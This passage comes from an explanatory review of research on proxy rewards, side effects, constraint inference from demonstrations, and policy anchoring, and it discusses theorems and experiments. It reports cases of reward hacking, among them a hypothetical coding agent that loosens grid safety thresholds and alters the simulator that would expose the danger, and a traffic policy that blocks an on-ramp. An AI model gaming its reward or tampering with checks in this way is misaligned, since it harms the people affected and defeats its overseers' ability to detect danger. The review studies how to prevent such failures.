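The theorem also covers constraints, because a rule such as "quiet must be at least 5" raises the minimum for quiet from 0 to 5. Suppose the apartment building has 20 units of resources, spread evenly over speed, quiet, clear exits and locked doors, each with a minimum of 0. If the engineers reward speed alone, the robot moves all 20 units to speed. If they also require at least 5 units of quiet, speed gets 15 units, quiet keeps 5, and clear exits and locked doors still drop to 0.

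Theorem 1 does not show that this outcome is bad. That depends on how people value the attributes. Suppose each extra unit of an attribute matters less than the one before, and that people care twice as much about speed as about any other attribute. One formula with these properties is

$$U = 2\sqrt{\text{speed}} + \sqrt{\text{quiet}} + \sqrt{\text{exits}} + \sqrt{\text{doors}}$$

| What the engineers specify | Speed | Quiet | Clear exits | Locked doors | True utility |
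|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting state) | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 11.18 |
| Reward speed | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.94 |
| Reward speed, quiet at least 5 | 15 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 9.98 |
| Reward speed, quiet and exits at least 3 | 14 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 10.95 |
| Reward speed, all three others at least 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11.83 |

With a complete list of constraints, the robot improves the building and comes very close to the best possible split. When the list leaves them out, the doors fall to zero and people end up worse off than if they had never switched the robot on.

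A constraint can also shift damage from one attribute to another before the robot has finished raising speed. Suppose the robot has raised speed only to 10 so far, lowering every attribute it is allowed to reduce by the same amount. Without constraints, quiet, exits and doors would each be at 3.33. If quiet must stay at 5, exits and doors would each be at 2.5.

In this example, the floors at zero limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 2 shows when the harm has no such limit. The theorem requires, roughly, that moving the world far enough in any direction be either impossible or undesirable. Then, for any incomplete proxy and any level of true utility, however low, complete optimization pushes true utility to that level or below it if at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. The paper illustrates this with a recommendation system whose designers care about advertising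 revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Optimizing revenue and engagement quality helped at first and then did net harm, and so did optimizing any other pair.

Both theorems depend on competition for resources. If keeping the exits clear used no resource that could speed up deliveries, the robot would gain nothing by blocking them, and Theorem 1 would not apply. At the landing, clear exits and fast deliveries compete because pushing the cart to the alcove takes a minute. But many things that people value take none of a courier's time, and the model gives no reason to expect that the robot would harm them.

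The theorems also assume that the proxy never changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can gain steadily if they keep revising the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most to them per unit of resource. For this to work, the robot must not waste resources and must change the world slowly enough for people to respond. If the robot can waste resources, it could trade an enormous loss in one attribute for a tiny gain in another before anyone reacts, and the only safe choice is to switch it off immediately.

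### A complete list with the wrong weights

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) considers a proxy that increases with every attribute people care about but may trade the attributes off at the wrong rates. It assumes that the set of possible states is bounded, and considers its frontier, the states where no attribute can rise without another falling. Theorem 6.1 states that for any frontier state, however little people value it, some proxy of this kind leads a sufficiently powerful optimizer to it. In one example, a restaurant system whose proxy includes both the number of meals and customer satisfaction spends its whole budget on serving as many meals as possible.

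In the apartment building, every split that adds up to 20 is on the frontier. The worst splits put all 20 units into just one of quiet, exits or doors, which gives a true utility of 4.47. Constraints help by removing these extremes. If every attribute, including speed, must stay at 3 or more, the worst state left on the frontier has a utility of 10.2. If the designers forget to set a minimum for the doors, the worst state has a utility of 8.9, even though the proxy still gives the doors some weight. A list of minimums can therefore make up for a badly weighted objective, but it works best when it is complete.

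Cross and colleagues also analyze worlds with a finite number of states, where the system's values match people's except in a small fraction of states. If people regard no state as perfect, a single wrong value is enough to cause a catastrophe, because the system may score the worst state highest. In their example, two trains approach a junction with two switches. People value three of the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which causes a crash, at 0. A system that values the first three correctly but scores the crash at 1 will steer toward the crash. With 20 switches there would be over a million settings, and the system would have to value every one correctly to rule out such a mistake.

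A constraint against turning both trains prevents the crash whatever the system's values are. If the system then misjudges one of the three remaining settings, the worst it can do is 0.4. Engineers can write this rule because they know in advance what a crash looks like.

These theorems prove that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect that when proxies have to match human values closely, the most natural ones will be well aligned. They still recommend designs that limit optimization, such as quantilizers.

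### How long the list would have to be

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) estimates how many bits of information about the true reward a designer must put into an objective before a very capable system can safely maximize it.

In the simplest version of their model, each possible outcome is safe with probability $p_{\text{safe}}$ and within the system's reach with probability $p_{\text{att}}$, independently of every other outcome. The designer has to fix the objective first, and only then does the system learn which outcomes it can reach. To end in a safe outcome with probability $V$, where $V$ is greater than $p_{\text{safe}}$, it needs an objective with at least

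$$\frac{1}{p_{\text{att}}}\left[V\log_2\frac{V}{p_{\text{safe}}} + (1-V)\log_2\frac{1-V}{1-p_{\text{safe}}}\right]$$

bits. The part in brackets is a KL divergence, measured in bits instead of nats. It is large when safe outcomes are rare. The factor in front reflects the need for backup plans. If only one outcome in a million is within reach, a designer listing safe outcomes would have to list about a million before reaching one that the system could bring about.

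If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, 1 in a million is reachable, and the designer requires only a 50% chance of safety, the bracketed term is about 4 bits and the objective needs about 4 million bits. A constraint can be represented in this model as a very low reward for any outcome that violates it, so its bits count toward the total. If each constraint supplied 100 bits and the designer used nothing else, at least 40,000 constraints would be needed.

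In this model, incompetent systems are fairly safe. A humanoid robot with random motor commands falls over and stays on the floor, while a superintelligent one with a random goal would rearrange the world to achieve it. A more realistic example is a coding agent that manages a power grid and is rewarded for having few outages. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor thresholds that trigger them, then alters the simulator that would have exposed the danger. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can patch any single failure of this kind, but argue that there are too many to list in advance.

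The large numbers depend heavily on assuming that outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, the system can infer nothing about the west exit from knowing that it is bad to block the east exit. A constraint such as "keep all exits clear" is useful because it settles a huge number of outcomes at once. Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem that allows for some dependence, with outcomes sorted into known groups that share the same reward. The bound then depends on how likely it is that the system can reach a whole group. They argue that similar outcomes tend to be reachable or unreachable together, which would keep the factor in the millions.

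But if a few broad groups cover most of what people care about, and a capable system can usually reach any of them, the factor is close to 1 and the bound shrinks to a handful of bits. The theorems show that a safe list must be very long if human values are numerous and unrelated, but they don't establish whether human values are like that.

Marklund and colleagues also prove that anchors can help. However few bits the designer can supply, some objective of that size improves on uninformed behavior if a KL penalty keeps the system close enough to that behavior. The baseline in this proof is a random choice among the best policies available to an uninformed system, so it contains no human habits. The proof also requires that some of those policies sometimes turn out better than others.

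### Freezing whatever nobody has released

The theorems so far concern limits on something that a designer singled out. A designer can instead forbid every change that nobody has approved. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) develops this approach for a robot that describes the world as a list of features, such as the position of a box or the cleanliness of a carpet. The robot knows that it may change some features, called free, and must not change others, called locked. The rest are unknown, and the robot treats them as locked until the user releases them.

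The rule takes the form of a constraint on the occupancy measure $x(s,a)$. The robot maximizes its reward subject to

$$x(s,a) = 0 \quad \text{for every } a \text{ and every state } s \text{ in which a locked or unknown feature has changed}$$

If the robot knows exactly how its actions affect the world, linear programming finds the best policy that satisfies this rule, whenever one exists. A vase that the user never mentioned is safe, as long as the list of features includes it. State constraints can therefore protect values that nobody singled out as important.

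The drawback is that the robot may be unable to do its job. In the paper's example, a robot has to turn off a switch. The quickest route dirties a carpet. The next best routes all involve opening a door, and two of them also involve moving a box. Asking the user about every feature would be tedious, so Zhang and colleagues prune the list. One box and one outside door are irrelevant, because the robot would gain nothing by changing them, whatever the user said about the other features. From the relevant features, the robot picks a small set to ask about that minimizes its worst-case regret, meaning how much better it might have done with a different question. In 1,500 simulated rooms with 10 carpets each, this method found questions as good as those from an exhaustive search, with less computation.

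That version assumes that the robot starts with at least one safe route and is looking for a better one. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2020) drops this assumption. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it finds a safe policy or proves that there is none. The order of the questions affects how many it has to ask. Suppose two routes both change a feature that the user will release with probability 0.5, and each also changes a feature of its own that the user will release with probability 0.6. Asking about the shared feature first takes 1.7 questions on average, while always asking next about the feature that the user is most likely to release takes 2.24.

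In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, freezing the unmentioned attributes makes any gain in the proxy an equal gain in true utility, provided the proxy values the other attributes correctly. But freezing can also prevent improvement. In the apartment building, all 20 units are already in use, so a robot that may not change quiet, exits or doors cannot raise speed above 5. If the manager unfreezes quiet and tells the robot how people weigh it against speed, the robot moves to 8 units of speed and 2 of quiet. True utility then rises from 11.18 to 11.54, with exits and doors unchanged. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that repeating this step leads to the best possible state if people always unfreeze the attributes that matter most and least to them per unit of resource.

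A freeze can also make the robot interfere with other people's choices. The rule of Zhang and colleagues forbids certain states no matter who causes them. If a resident might move a locked box, the robot either has no safe policy or has to stop the resident. An anchor avoids this problem as long as the human couriers left residents alone.

### Penalties on change, and what they overlook

A softer approach penalizes the system for change instead of forbidding it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a proposal by Stuart Armstrong and Benjamin Levinstein to penalize the difference between the likely state of the world and what it would have been if the system had never existed. Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed a penalty on lost options, which applies when the system makes some states harder to reach than they would otherwise be. Slides from Krakovna's talk, published by the Future of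 Life Institute (2019), leave open how to scale such methods to more complex environments and whether people could teach a system to avoid side effects without measuring them.

Penalties on change also discourage changes that people want. Achiam objects to rules that allow only reversible actions because they exclude good irreversible actions along with bad ones. A courier's grocery delivery, for example, becomes irreversible as soon as the resident eats the groceries. Some harms, however, are easy to reverse. The robot can move its cart away from the fire exit at any time, so a penalty on lost options would be very small for blocking the exit unless a fire broke out.

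Like every other state constraint, freezes and change penalties also apply only to variables in the system's description of the world. Zhang and colleagues assume that the robot receives a suitable list of features and that the user understands it. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) studies what happens when the description is incomplete. In its example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box across it, unaware that this is a side effect. If the rug's cleanliness is not a feature, the robot cannot freeze it or ask about it.

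An anchor can protect something even if the robot has no variable for it. Suppose the human couriers lift their carts over a metal door sill at night because the rattle wakes people up. The robot's description of the world may contain nothing about noise or sleep. If the robot can detect that it is night and a sill is ahead, an anchor still gives it a reason to lift the cart. But lifting takes extra time, so if the anchor is weak, the robot would soon roll its cart over the sill to earn the speed reward.

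## Experiments that infer unstated values from what people did

An anchor preserves people's habits without identifying the values behind them. Researchers have also tried to infer those values from people's behavior and give them to the machine as a reward or a constraint. This tests the premise behind anchors, because it can succeed only if behavior contains information about values nobody stated.

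### What an unbroken vase reveals

The robot in Shah and colleagues' experiment sees only the room in which it starts work, with no record of anyone's behavior. Alice, a simulated person, asks it to go to a purple door and forgets to mention a vase in the way. But Alice has been walking around the room for some time and the vase is still intact, which suggests that she was avoiding it.

Suppose an indifferent person would knock the vase over on 1 trip in 10, and a careful person on 1 trip in 1,000. After 30 trips, the vase has a 4% chance of being intact if the person is indifferent and a 97% chance if they are careful. An intact vase is therefore about 23 times as likely if Alice cares about it as if she doesn't.

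The algorithm, called Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, applies this reasoning to every feature of the room at once. It describes a state $s$ by a list of features $f(s)$, such as the number of broken vases, and assumes that Alice's reward is a weighted sum $\theta^{T} f(s)$ with unknown weights $\theta$. It also assumes that Alice acts almost at random when her options are about equally good, and nearly always picks the best option when it is much better than the others. For any choice of weights, the algorithm can then calculate how likely each possible past was, and add up the pasts that end in the present state $s_0$:

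$$p(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} p(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

The algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make the present state more probable. In the vase room, this gives broken vases a negative weight. It also mistakenly gives carpets a small positive weight, because the routes to Alice's door usually cross them. The robot then maximizes Alice's inferred reward plus $\lambda$ times the reward the engineers wrote. The researchers tune $\lambda$.

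### Inference against penalties on change

Shah and colleagues compared their algorithm with two of the change penalties described earlier. The deviation penalty grows with any difference between the room's current and original features. The reachability penalty, from Krakovna and colleagues, penalizes lost options.

| Environment | Written reward alone | Deviation penalty | Reachability penalty | Simulating the past |
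|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Toy train | Fails | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Apples | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Batteries, running train rewarded | Succeeds | Only if small | Only if small | Succeeds |
| Batteries, running train unmentioned | Fails | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Far-away vase | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds | Fails |

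The toy train circles a track and breaks if the robot steps on it. The robot with the deviation penalty broke the train immediately, because a broken train stays where it is. The new algorithm put no weight on the train's position, which changes constantly and doesn't help explain the present.

In the apple environment, the written reward is zero. The basket was empty when Alice started and now holds two apples, so the algorithm infers that she wants apples picked, and the robot picks more. A penalty on change could not produce this behavior because it can only discourage the robot from acting.

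The battery environment has a train that stops after ten steps without a new battery. One of the two spare batteries is gone and the train is running. From this, the algorithm infers that Alice wants the train to run, whereas both change penalties count using the last battery as damage. The algorithm also wrongly infers that she dislikes batteries, since that would explain the missing battery almost as well as wanting the train to run. The robot still does the right thing here, but the false preference could cause trouble in another room.

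### The vase that nobody walked past

In the last environment, the vase is far from Alice's route but directly on the robot's. Alice would have left it intact whether or not she cared about it, so its survival isn't evidence of whether she cared. The algorithm gave broken vases a weight near zero, and the robot walked through the vase. With either change penalty, the robot didn't break it, because those penalties don't depend on what Alice did.

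The algorithm did save this vase when it was not given Alice's starting position and treated every position as equally likely. It then had to consider that she might have started at the purple door, where the shortest route to her goal runs over the vase. But this is poor evidence that behavior reveals the value, because the robot counted Alice as having avoided a vase she never came near, and it behaved worse when given her actual starting position.

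The algorithm also needs an estimate of how long Alice has been active. When the researchers set this estimate too low, the algorithm learned little. When they set it too high, the algorithm still learned what to avoid, since a vase that survives longer is stronger evidence of care. But it became worse at inferring tasks, because someone who picks only two apples in 100 steps doesn't seem to want apples much. The state of the world therefore seems to be a more dependable guide to unstated prohibitions than to unstated goals.

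People value some things that have never depended on their restraint. Shah and colleagues give the example of oxygen in the atmosphere. Their algorithm would not infer that anyone wants it, because it is there regardless of what people do. They consider this a minor problem for household robots but possibly an important one for more capable systems.

### From a record to a constraint

Inverse constrained reinforcement learning infers an explicit constraint from a record of actions. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two bridges. The lower bridge is the quicker way to a goal, but a lion occupies it in the real world. The simulator where the robot trains has no lion. An expert who knows about the lion takes the upper bridge, and the robot can infer from this detour that the lower bridge is off-limits, even if it never learns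 why.

In their model, the probability of a route $\tau$ is proportional to $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$, where $r$ is the known reward and $\beta$ says how consistently the expert pursues it. Routes that violate the constraint set $C$ have probability zero. If a record of $N$ routes contains no violations, its probability is

$$p(\text{record} \mid C) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} \frac{e^{\beta r(\tau_i)}}{Z_C}$$

where $Z_C$ adds up $e^{\beta r(\tau)}$ over every permitted route. Forbidding something that nobody did shrinks $Z_C$ and makes the record more probable, and the effect is largest for routes with high rewards. The method therefore tends to forbid well-paid behavior that the experts passed up. An extra term in the training objective discourages it from adding more constraints than it needs.

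In one experiment, a simulated vehicle earned 3 points each time it drove onto a gold tile, and its designers wanted it to drive laps around a track. When trained on the reward alone, it moved back and forth on a single tile. When it was also trained with constraints learned from an expert that drove laps, it matched the expert. In another experiment, Anwar and colleagues learned a constraint from a simulated four-legged robot and applied it to two different robots, one of which had two disabled legs. Both robots matched experts. Two simpler methods also prevented all violations, but they forbade so much that the robots earned less reward than robots that ignored the constraint.

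The human couriers blocked the fire exit once in 100 rounds. A strict constraint can't explain their record, because it gives any record with a violation a probability of zero. In *Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations*, Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues (2021) infer penalties instead of strict constraints, since people sometimes break a rule for a good reason, such as speeding in an emergency.

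In a model of this kind with $\beta = 1$, an act that saves one minute and carries a penalty $c$ has odds of $e^{1-c}$ against the alternative. The couriers blocked the exit at odds of 1 to 99, which implies a penalty of about 5.6, and wedged the security door open at odds of 60 to 40, which implies a penalty of about 0.6. A robot that maximizes minutes saved minus penalties would never block the exit and would always wedge the door open, so it would behave better than the couriers at the exit but worse at the door.

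The penalties also depend on $\beta$, which can't be determined from the record. If the couriers responded only a quarter as strongly to saving time, the same record would imply a penalty of about 19 at the exit. The difference matters if blocking the exit ever saves ten minutes, because a penalty of 5.6 would no longer prevent it.

### Why one task forbids too much

Suppose all the recorded couriers deliver to the north wing. Their behavior fits both a rule against blocking fire exits and a rule against using the south stairs. An observer can't tell from the record which rule applies until a courier has a reason to go south.

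*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) explains why constraints learned from one task often forbid too much. In its game, a learner maximizes a known reward under a constraint, while an opponent chooses the constraint that penalizes the learner most relative to the expert. A learner that explores at random sometimes enters every state it can reach, so the opponent gains by forbidding every state the expert didn't visit, including harmless ones.

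The spurious prohibitions do little damage on the original task. Kim and colleagues prove that, with enough rounds of the game, some learned constraint leads to a policy that gets at least as much reward as the expert and violates the true constraint hardly any more than the expert does. The proof assumes that the true constraint is among the opponent's options. The prohibitions become a problem when someone gives the robot a new task and they prevent it from doing what the task requires.

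The solution is to make the opponent choose one constraint for several tasks. In the experiment, a simulated four-legged robot crossed a maze whose walls it could walk through for a penalty. The experts were policies the researchers had trained with the true walls, and each of the ten tasks had its own combination of start and goal. From a single task, the method learned imaginary walls that would have blocked more than half of the tasks. With all ten, it approximately recovered the maze. Learning a separate constraint from each task and then combining the ten did not work.

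Kim and colleagues also calculate that identifying a constraint completely requires as many distinct expert policies as the number of states times the number of actions, so a grid with 100 squares and five moves needs 500. Each expert must also have been able to earn more reward by breaking the constraint. If all tasks are drawn at random from the same fixed distribution, far fewer policies are enough to make the robot safe on average over new tasks, but this doesn't guarantee safety on an unusual task.

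The requirement that experts give something up is the mathematical form of the far-away vase. Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, use a standard condition for optimal behavior under a constraint $c \le 0$:

$$\lambda\,c = 0, \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

Here $\lambda$ measures how strongly the constraint restricts the expert. When the expert stays clear of the limit, $c$ is negative and $\lambda$ must be zero, so the constraint has no local effect on behavior. People therefore reveal a value only when they have the chance and a reason to violate it but choose not to.

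Their method looks for such occasions by simulation. Using only safe demonstrations, it learns how actions change the world, generates nearby behavior that would have earned more reward, and treats that behavior as evidence of what the expert had to avoid. In simulated control tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed datasets. But it assumes that the demonstrations are close to optimal. If a courier never noticed a shortcut, the method could wrongly infer a rule against taking it.

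### What to assume where nobody went

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, pooled unlabeled routes from two kinds of simulated expert, ten from each, on a six-by-six grid. One kind preferred grass and the other rocks, but neither could enter water. Their method considers only squares that no expert visited, and marks a square as forbidden if ruling it out makes the pooled routes sufficiently more probable. It correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary squares that no expert had reason to visit.

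This error is the opposite of breaking the far-away vase. In both experiments the behavior contained no evidence, so the result depended on the method's default. Permitting actions by default risks the vase, while prohibiting them may stop the robot from doing its job.

*Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* (Lindner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for inferring which policies are safe without knowing what reward each demonstrator was pursuing. The method describes each demonstrated policy by its average features, such as how often it speeds or how close it drives to other cars, and assumes that every cost is a weighted sum of these features. If two policies keep each total cost within its limit, so does any policy whose averages are a mixture of theirs. The robot may therefore use any policy whose averages match some mixture of the demonstrations,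 and must avoid all others. Lindner and colleagues prove that all the permitted policies are safe, and that no larger set is certain to be safe without further assumptions.

The test used a simulated road intersection, with demonstrations from policies optimized for different routes and driving styles. After seeing only left and right turns, the method produced safe policies for driving straight ahead. With about 200 demonstrations, its policies also earned high rewards. When the search found no policy inside the permitted set, the car stopped before the intersection, which is safe but earns no reward. A standard method that infers rewards instead of constraints usually avoided crashes, because crashes also lowered the reward, but it ignored speed limits and safe distances.

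The experiment compared the learned constraints with an idealized imitator, which stored the demonstrated policies and picked the best one for the new reward. The imitator did well on familiar tasks but much worse at driving straight ahead, and it became unsafe when aggressive drivers replaced the defensive ones. The learned constraints remained safe in both tests. This favors extracting a constraint over copying behavior when conditions change, although an anchored policy has more freedom than this imitator.

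Kim and colleagues object that such a method only replays what experts did. How true this is depends on the features. If the features record every action in every state, the method allows only mixtures of the demonstrations. Coarser features allow new behavior, but the guarantee then covers only costs that those features can express.

### Learning from a person at a keyboard

Most of these experiments use simulated experts that obey the constraint by design. They show that an algorithm can recover a value from behavior that respects it, but not that people respect it. In *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026) recorded people controlling simulated robots by keyboard, with 40 runs for each of four tasks. The human runs had no safety violations, so on the measured costs they were k-adequate with $k = 0$.

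Their algorithm, SafeQIL, receives the task reward but not the safety costs. It trains a classifier to detect whether a state resembles the demonstrated ones. In unfamiliar states, a penalty largely replaces the task reward, and the algorithm also discourages value estimates higher than the one for a matched demonstration. In familiar states, the robot can still learn from its own experience. The table compares SafeQIL with training on the reward alone and with VICRL, an earlier method that estimates which constraints are likely. Each entry gives the average reward followed by the average safety cost.

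| Task | Human | Reward alone | SafeQIL | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal among hazards | 11.4 / 0 | 27.5 / 49 | 5.3 / 34 | 21.9 / 63 |
| Circle within boundaries | 24.3 / 0 | 58.8 / 392 | 27.1 / 29 | 26.3 / 5 |
| Press buttons | 14.1 / 0 | 19.5 / 299 | −3.8 / 70 | −14.1 / 35 |
| Push an object | 7.5 / 0 | 1.5 / 245 | −0.6 / 57 | −9.1 / 56 |

The circling task gives the clearest support for the premise. Both methods earned slightly more reward than the human and had over 90% less safety cost than training on reward alone, although neither was told about the boundaries. On the goal task, SafeQIL reduced the cost by only 30% and lost 81% of the reward. On the other two tasks, both methods greatly reduced the cost but ended with negative rewards. The human completed those tasks without any violations, but 40 human runs were not enough for either method to learn to do the same.

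When Papadopoulos and Vouros used two, four and eight times as much human data on two of the tasks, the balance of reward and safety generally got worse. They suspect that the demonstrator's strategy drifted between sessions, so that similar situations were paired with conflicting actions. In the maze of Kim and colleagues, by contrast, the extra data came from new tasks and consistent artificial experts. More runs of the same task may reveal little more about what people avoid, and human demonstrations add noise.

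### What the researchers supplied

Several of these methods assume a known reward, which can be a serious error with human data. The couriers earned nothing for speed. If a courier walks slowly because of a sore knee, a method that assumes everyone wants to save time could infer from the lost minutes that walking fast is forbidden.

Many of these methods also need to know the dynamics, meaning how actions change the world. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (2018), an early attempt to find one unsafe region shared by several tasks, required both the dynamics and the demonstrators' cost functions. Shah and colleagues needed the dynamics because a robot without them can't tell whether a person arranged something or it would have been that way anyway. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021), by Lindner, Shah and colleagues, replaced the known dynamics and hand-coded features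 with learned ones. It reproduced a simulated robot's skill from a single state, which is closer to inferring the apple-picking task than to learning to avoid breaking a vase.

Even a correctly learned constraint may not suit a different machine. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that these methods recover the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures. Suppose the couriers always brake two meters before a staircase because a loaded cart needs that distance to stop. A robot with better brakes would brake earlier than it needs to, and a heavier robot that needs three meters could obey the learned constraint and still fall.

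Hand-coded features limit the results most. In the vase experiment, the researchers supplied a count of broken vases as a feature, so the algorithm only had to infer that Alice cared about it. The couriers' habit of lifting their carts over the metal sill at night would be harder to learn from, because no setting of the weights can represent a preference for quiet unless some feature describes noise.

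## Simulator experiments with part of the reward hidden

Anchoring a policy to a quiet baseline can keep a courier's cart quiet at night even if the anchor has no feature for noise. Researchers can test in a simulator whether unstated values survive optimization this way, because there they write both the true reward and the proxy reward. They train a policy on the proxy, which contains only part of the true reward, and then calculate how much true reward the policy earned.

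They compare this score with the scores of the baseline and a policy trained without an anchor. Some experiments also train a policy on the true reward to estimate how much improvement was possible.

### Quantilizers trained on human play

Carey adapted three standard simulated tasks and used recordings of people doing each one. In Mountain Car, a car is in a valley between two hills, with a finish line on the right. In Hopper, Carey and a student volunteer used six keys to steer a one-legged robot for about four hours in total. The third task was pinball, and its recordings came from an existing collection of Atari play.

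| Task | Human runs | Proxy reward | True reward | What full optimization produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is at each step | Finishing quickly | The car stayed on the right-hand hill and never finished |
| Hopper | 3,835 | Average forward lean | Staying up and moving forward | The robot leaned forward and fell over |
| Video Pinball | 380 | Game score | Game score minus a penalty for time the ball spends between two bumpers | The ball bounced between the bumpers indefinitely |

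These proxies are more reasonable than they appear from the results. In the human runs, for instance, hoppers that leaned further forward also tended to score higher on the true reward.

To build a quantilizer, Carey ranked the human runs by proxy reward, kept the top fraction $q$, and trained a network to predict what the player did in those runs. An imitator learned from all the runs. The quantilizers earned more true reward than full optimization on all three tasks. The Hopper quantilizer with $q$ = 0.01 also clearly beat the imitator, but those with larger $q$ barely improved on the imitator, and on the other two tasks the quantilizers did somewhat worse than it. Most of the protection therefore came from copying people rather than from selecting the runs with the highest proxy reward.

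Of the three tasks, Taylor's guarantee applies only to pinball, because the hidden reward there is a penalty and can't rise above zero. The theory therefore predicted that quantilizers would do best at pinball, but they didn't even earn more proxy reward there as $q$ shrank. Lack of data may be part of the reason, since the top hundredth of 380 games is about four games, compared with 38 runs for Hopper.

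The successful Hopper quantilizer also differed from the one in the theorem. At each joint, it applied the average of the movements its network predicted, rather than picking at random among human actions. The players could only push a joint with full force in either direction or leave it alone, so the average could be a gentle push that no player had made. The result is evidence that imitating selected runs can work, but only weak evidence for the theorem.

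### What Laidlaw and colleagues hid, and from which baselines

Laidlaw and colleagues tested anchors in five environments. Each has a proxy that correlates with the true reward under the baseline, but optimizing the proxy without an anchor leads to reward hacking.

| Environment | Proxy reward | True reward | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Average speed of all cars | Short average commute | Imitation of a standard formula for human driving |
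| Pandemic | Few infections, with small terms for looser and steadier restrictions | The same, minus the political cost of restrictions | Imitation of government strategies and hand-written ones |
| Glucose control | Low cost of treatment | Low health risk for the patient | Imitation of an automatic insulin controller |
| Language model | Score from a small learned judge | Score from a judge over 100 times larger | A model trained on example answers |
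| Tomato watering | Tomatoes that look watered | Tomatoes that are watered | A policy trained on the true reward, with 10% random actions |

The two rewards can differ only slightly. In the traffic environment described in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, both rewards include acceleration and the distance between cars, with the same weights, and differ only in whether they count speed or commute time. In the pandemic environment, the missing political cost has the same weight as infections.

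Unlike Carey's, none of the five baselines is a direct recording of individual people. The driving baseline is a network the researchers trained on data from the Intelligent Driver Model, a formula that approximates how people drive. The insulin controller is a feedback rule whose settings came from experts. The government strategies come closest to human conduct. In the tomato environment, the researchers trained the baseline on the reward they then hid, so it was bound to contain the missing value. These experiments can therefore show whether an anchor carries over a value from a baseline that respects it, but they give little evidence about which values human behavior respects.

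Laidlaw and colleagues also adjusted the training settings until reward hacking occurred in runs without an anchor. This makes sense for testing a remedy, but it means the results can't show how common reward hacking is.

### How an occupancy anchor enters the reward

The researchers compared penalties on action probabilities with penalties on the occupancy measure, counting either states alone or states and actions together. For the occupancy penalties, they used the second network mentioned earlier to estimate how much more often the new policy made each visit than the baseline did. They then trained the policy on an adjusted reward:

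$$R'(s,a) = R_{\text{proxy}}(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{\chi^2}}\cdot\frac{\mu_\pi(s,a)}{\mu_0(s,a)}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the anchor, $\chi^2$ is the estimated chi-squared divergence, and the last fraction is the ratio of the two visiting rates. The penalty for a situation that has become five times as common as under the baseline is five times the penalty for one whose frequency hasn't changed. The researchers repeated these steps throughout training because the visiting rates change with the policy.

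The table gives the true reward for the main methods, with traffic and glucose in thousands. Higher (less negative) is better. Each result for a trained policy is the median of five training runs, and each anchored result uses the strength that worked best.

| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Language model | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No anchor | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
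| Baseline | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Anchor on actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Anchor on actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| Anchor on states visited, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| Anchor on states and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

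Every policy ended far below its baseline without an anchor and above it with the best anchor. In traffic and glucose control, the anchor on states and actions achieved about 85% of the improvement from training on the true reward. In the tomato task it did better than training on the true reward, so the bottom row is an estimate of what was possible, not a strict limit.

### The blocked on-ramp

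The unanchored traffic policy stopped a car on the on-ramp because this raises the average speed. Suppose 30 cars are on the highway and 5 are waiting to join it. If those 5 merge, all 35 cars slow to 15 meters per second. If the first car on the ramp stops for good, the 5 on the ramp stand still while the 30 on the highway can travel at 25 meters per second, which gives an average of 21.4.

All the anchors prevented the blockage, including the simple ones on action probabilities. This is probably because blocking the ramp requires an action that human-like drivers almost never take. A car with room to merge must repeatedly stay where it is, and it incurs a large penalty each time. The courier's fire exit is similar, because blocking it is a single conspicuous act that people avoid.

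Anchoring worked here for an unstated value, since no term in the reward covered ramps or waiting drivers. The anchored cars also did better than the baseline on commute time, so they weren't simply copying it.

### The drifting glucose level

The insulin controller could save money without any conspicuous act, by giving slightly smaller doses at each of thousands of steps. An anchor on action probabilities penalized each smaller dose only slightly, while the patient's glucose level drifted.

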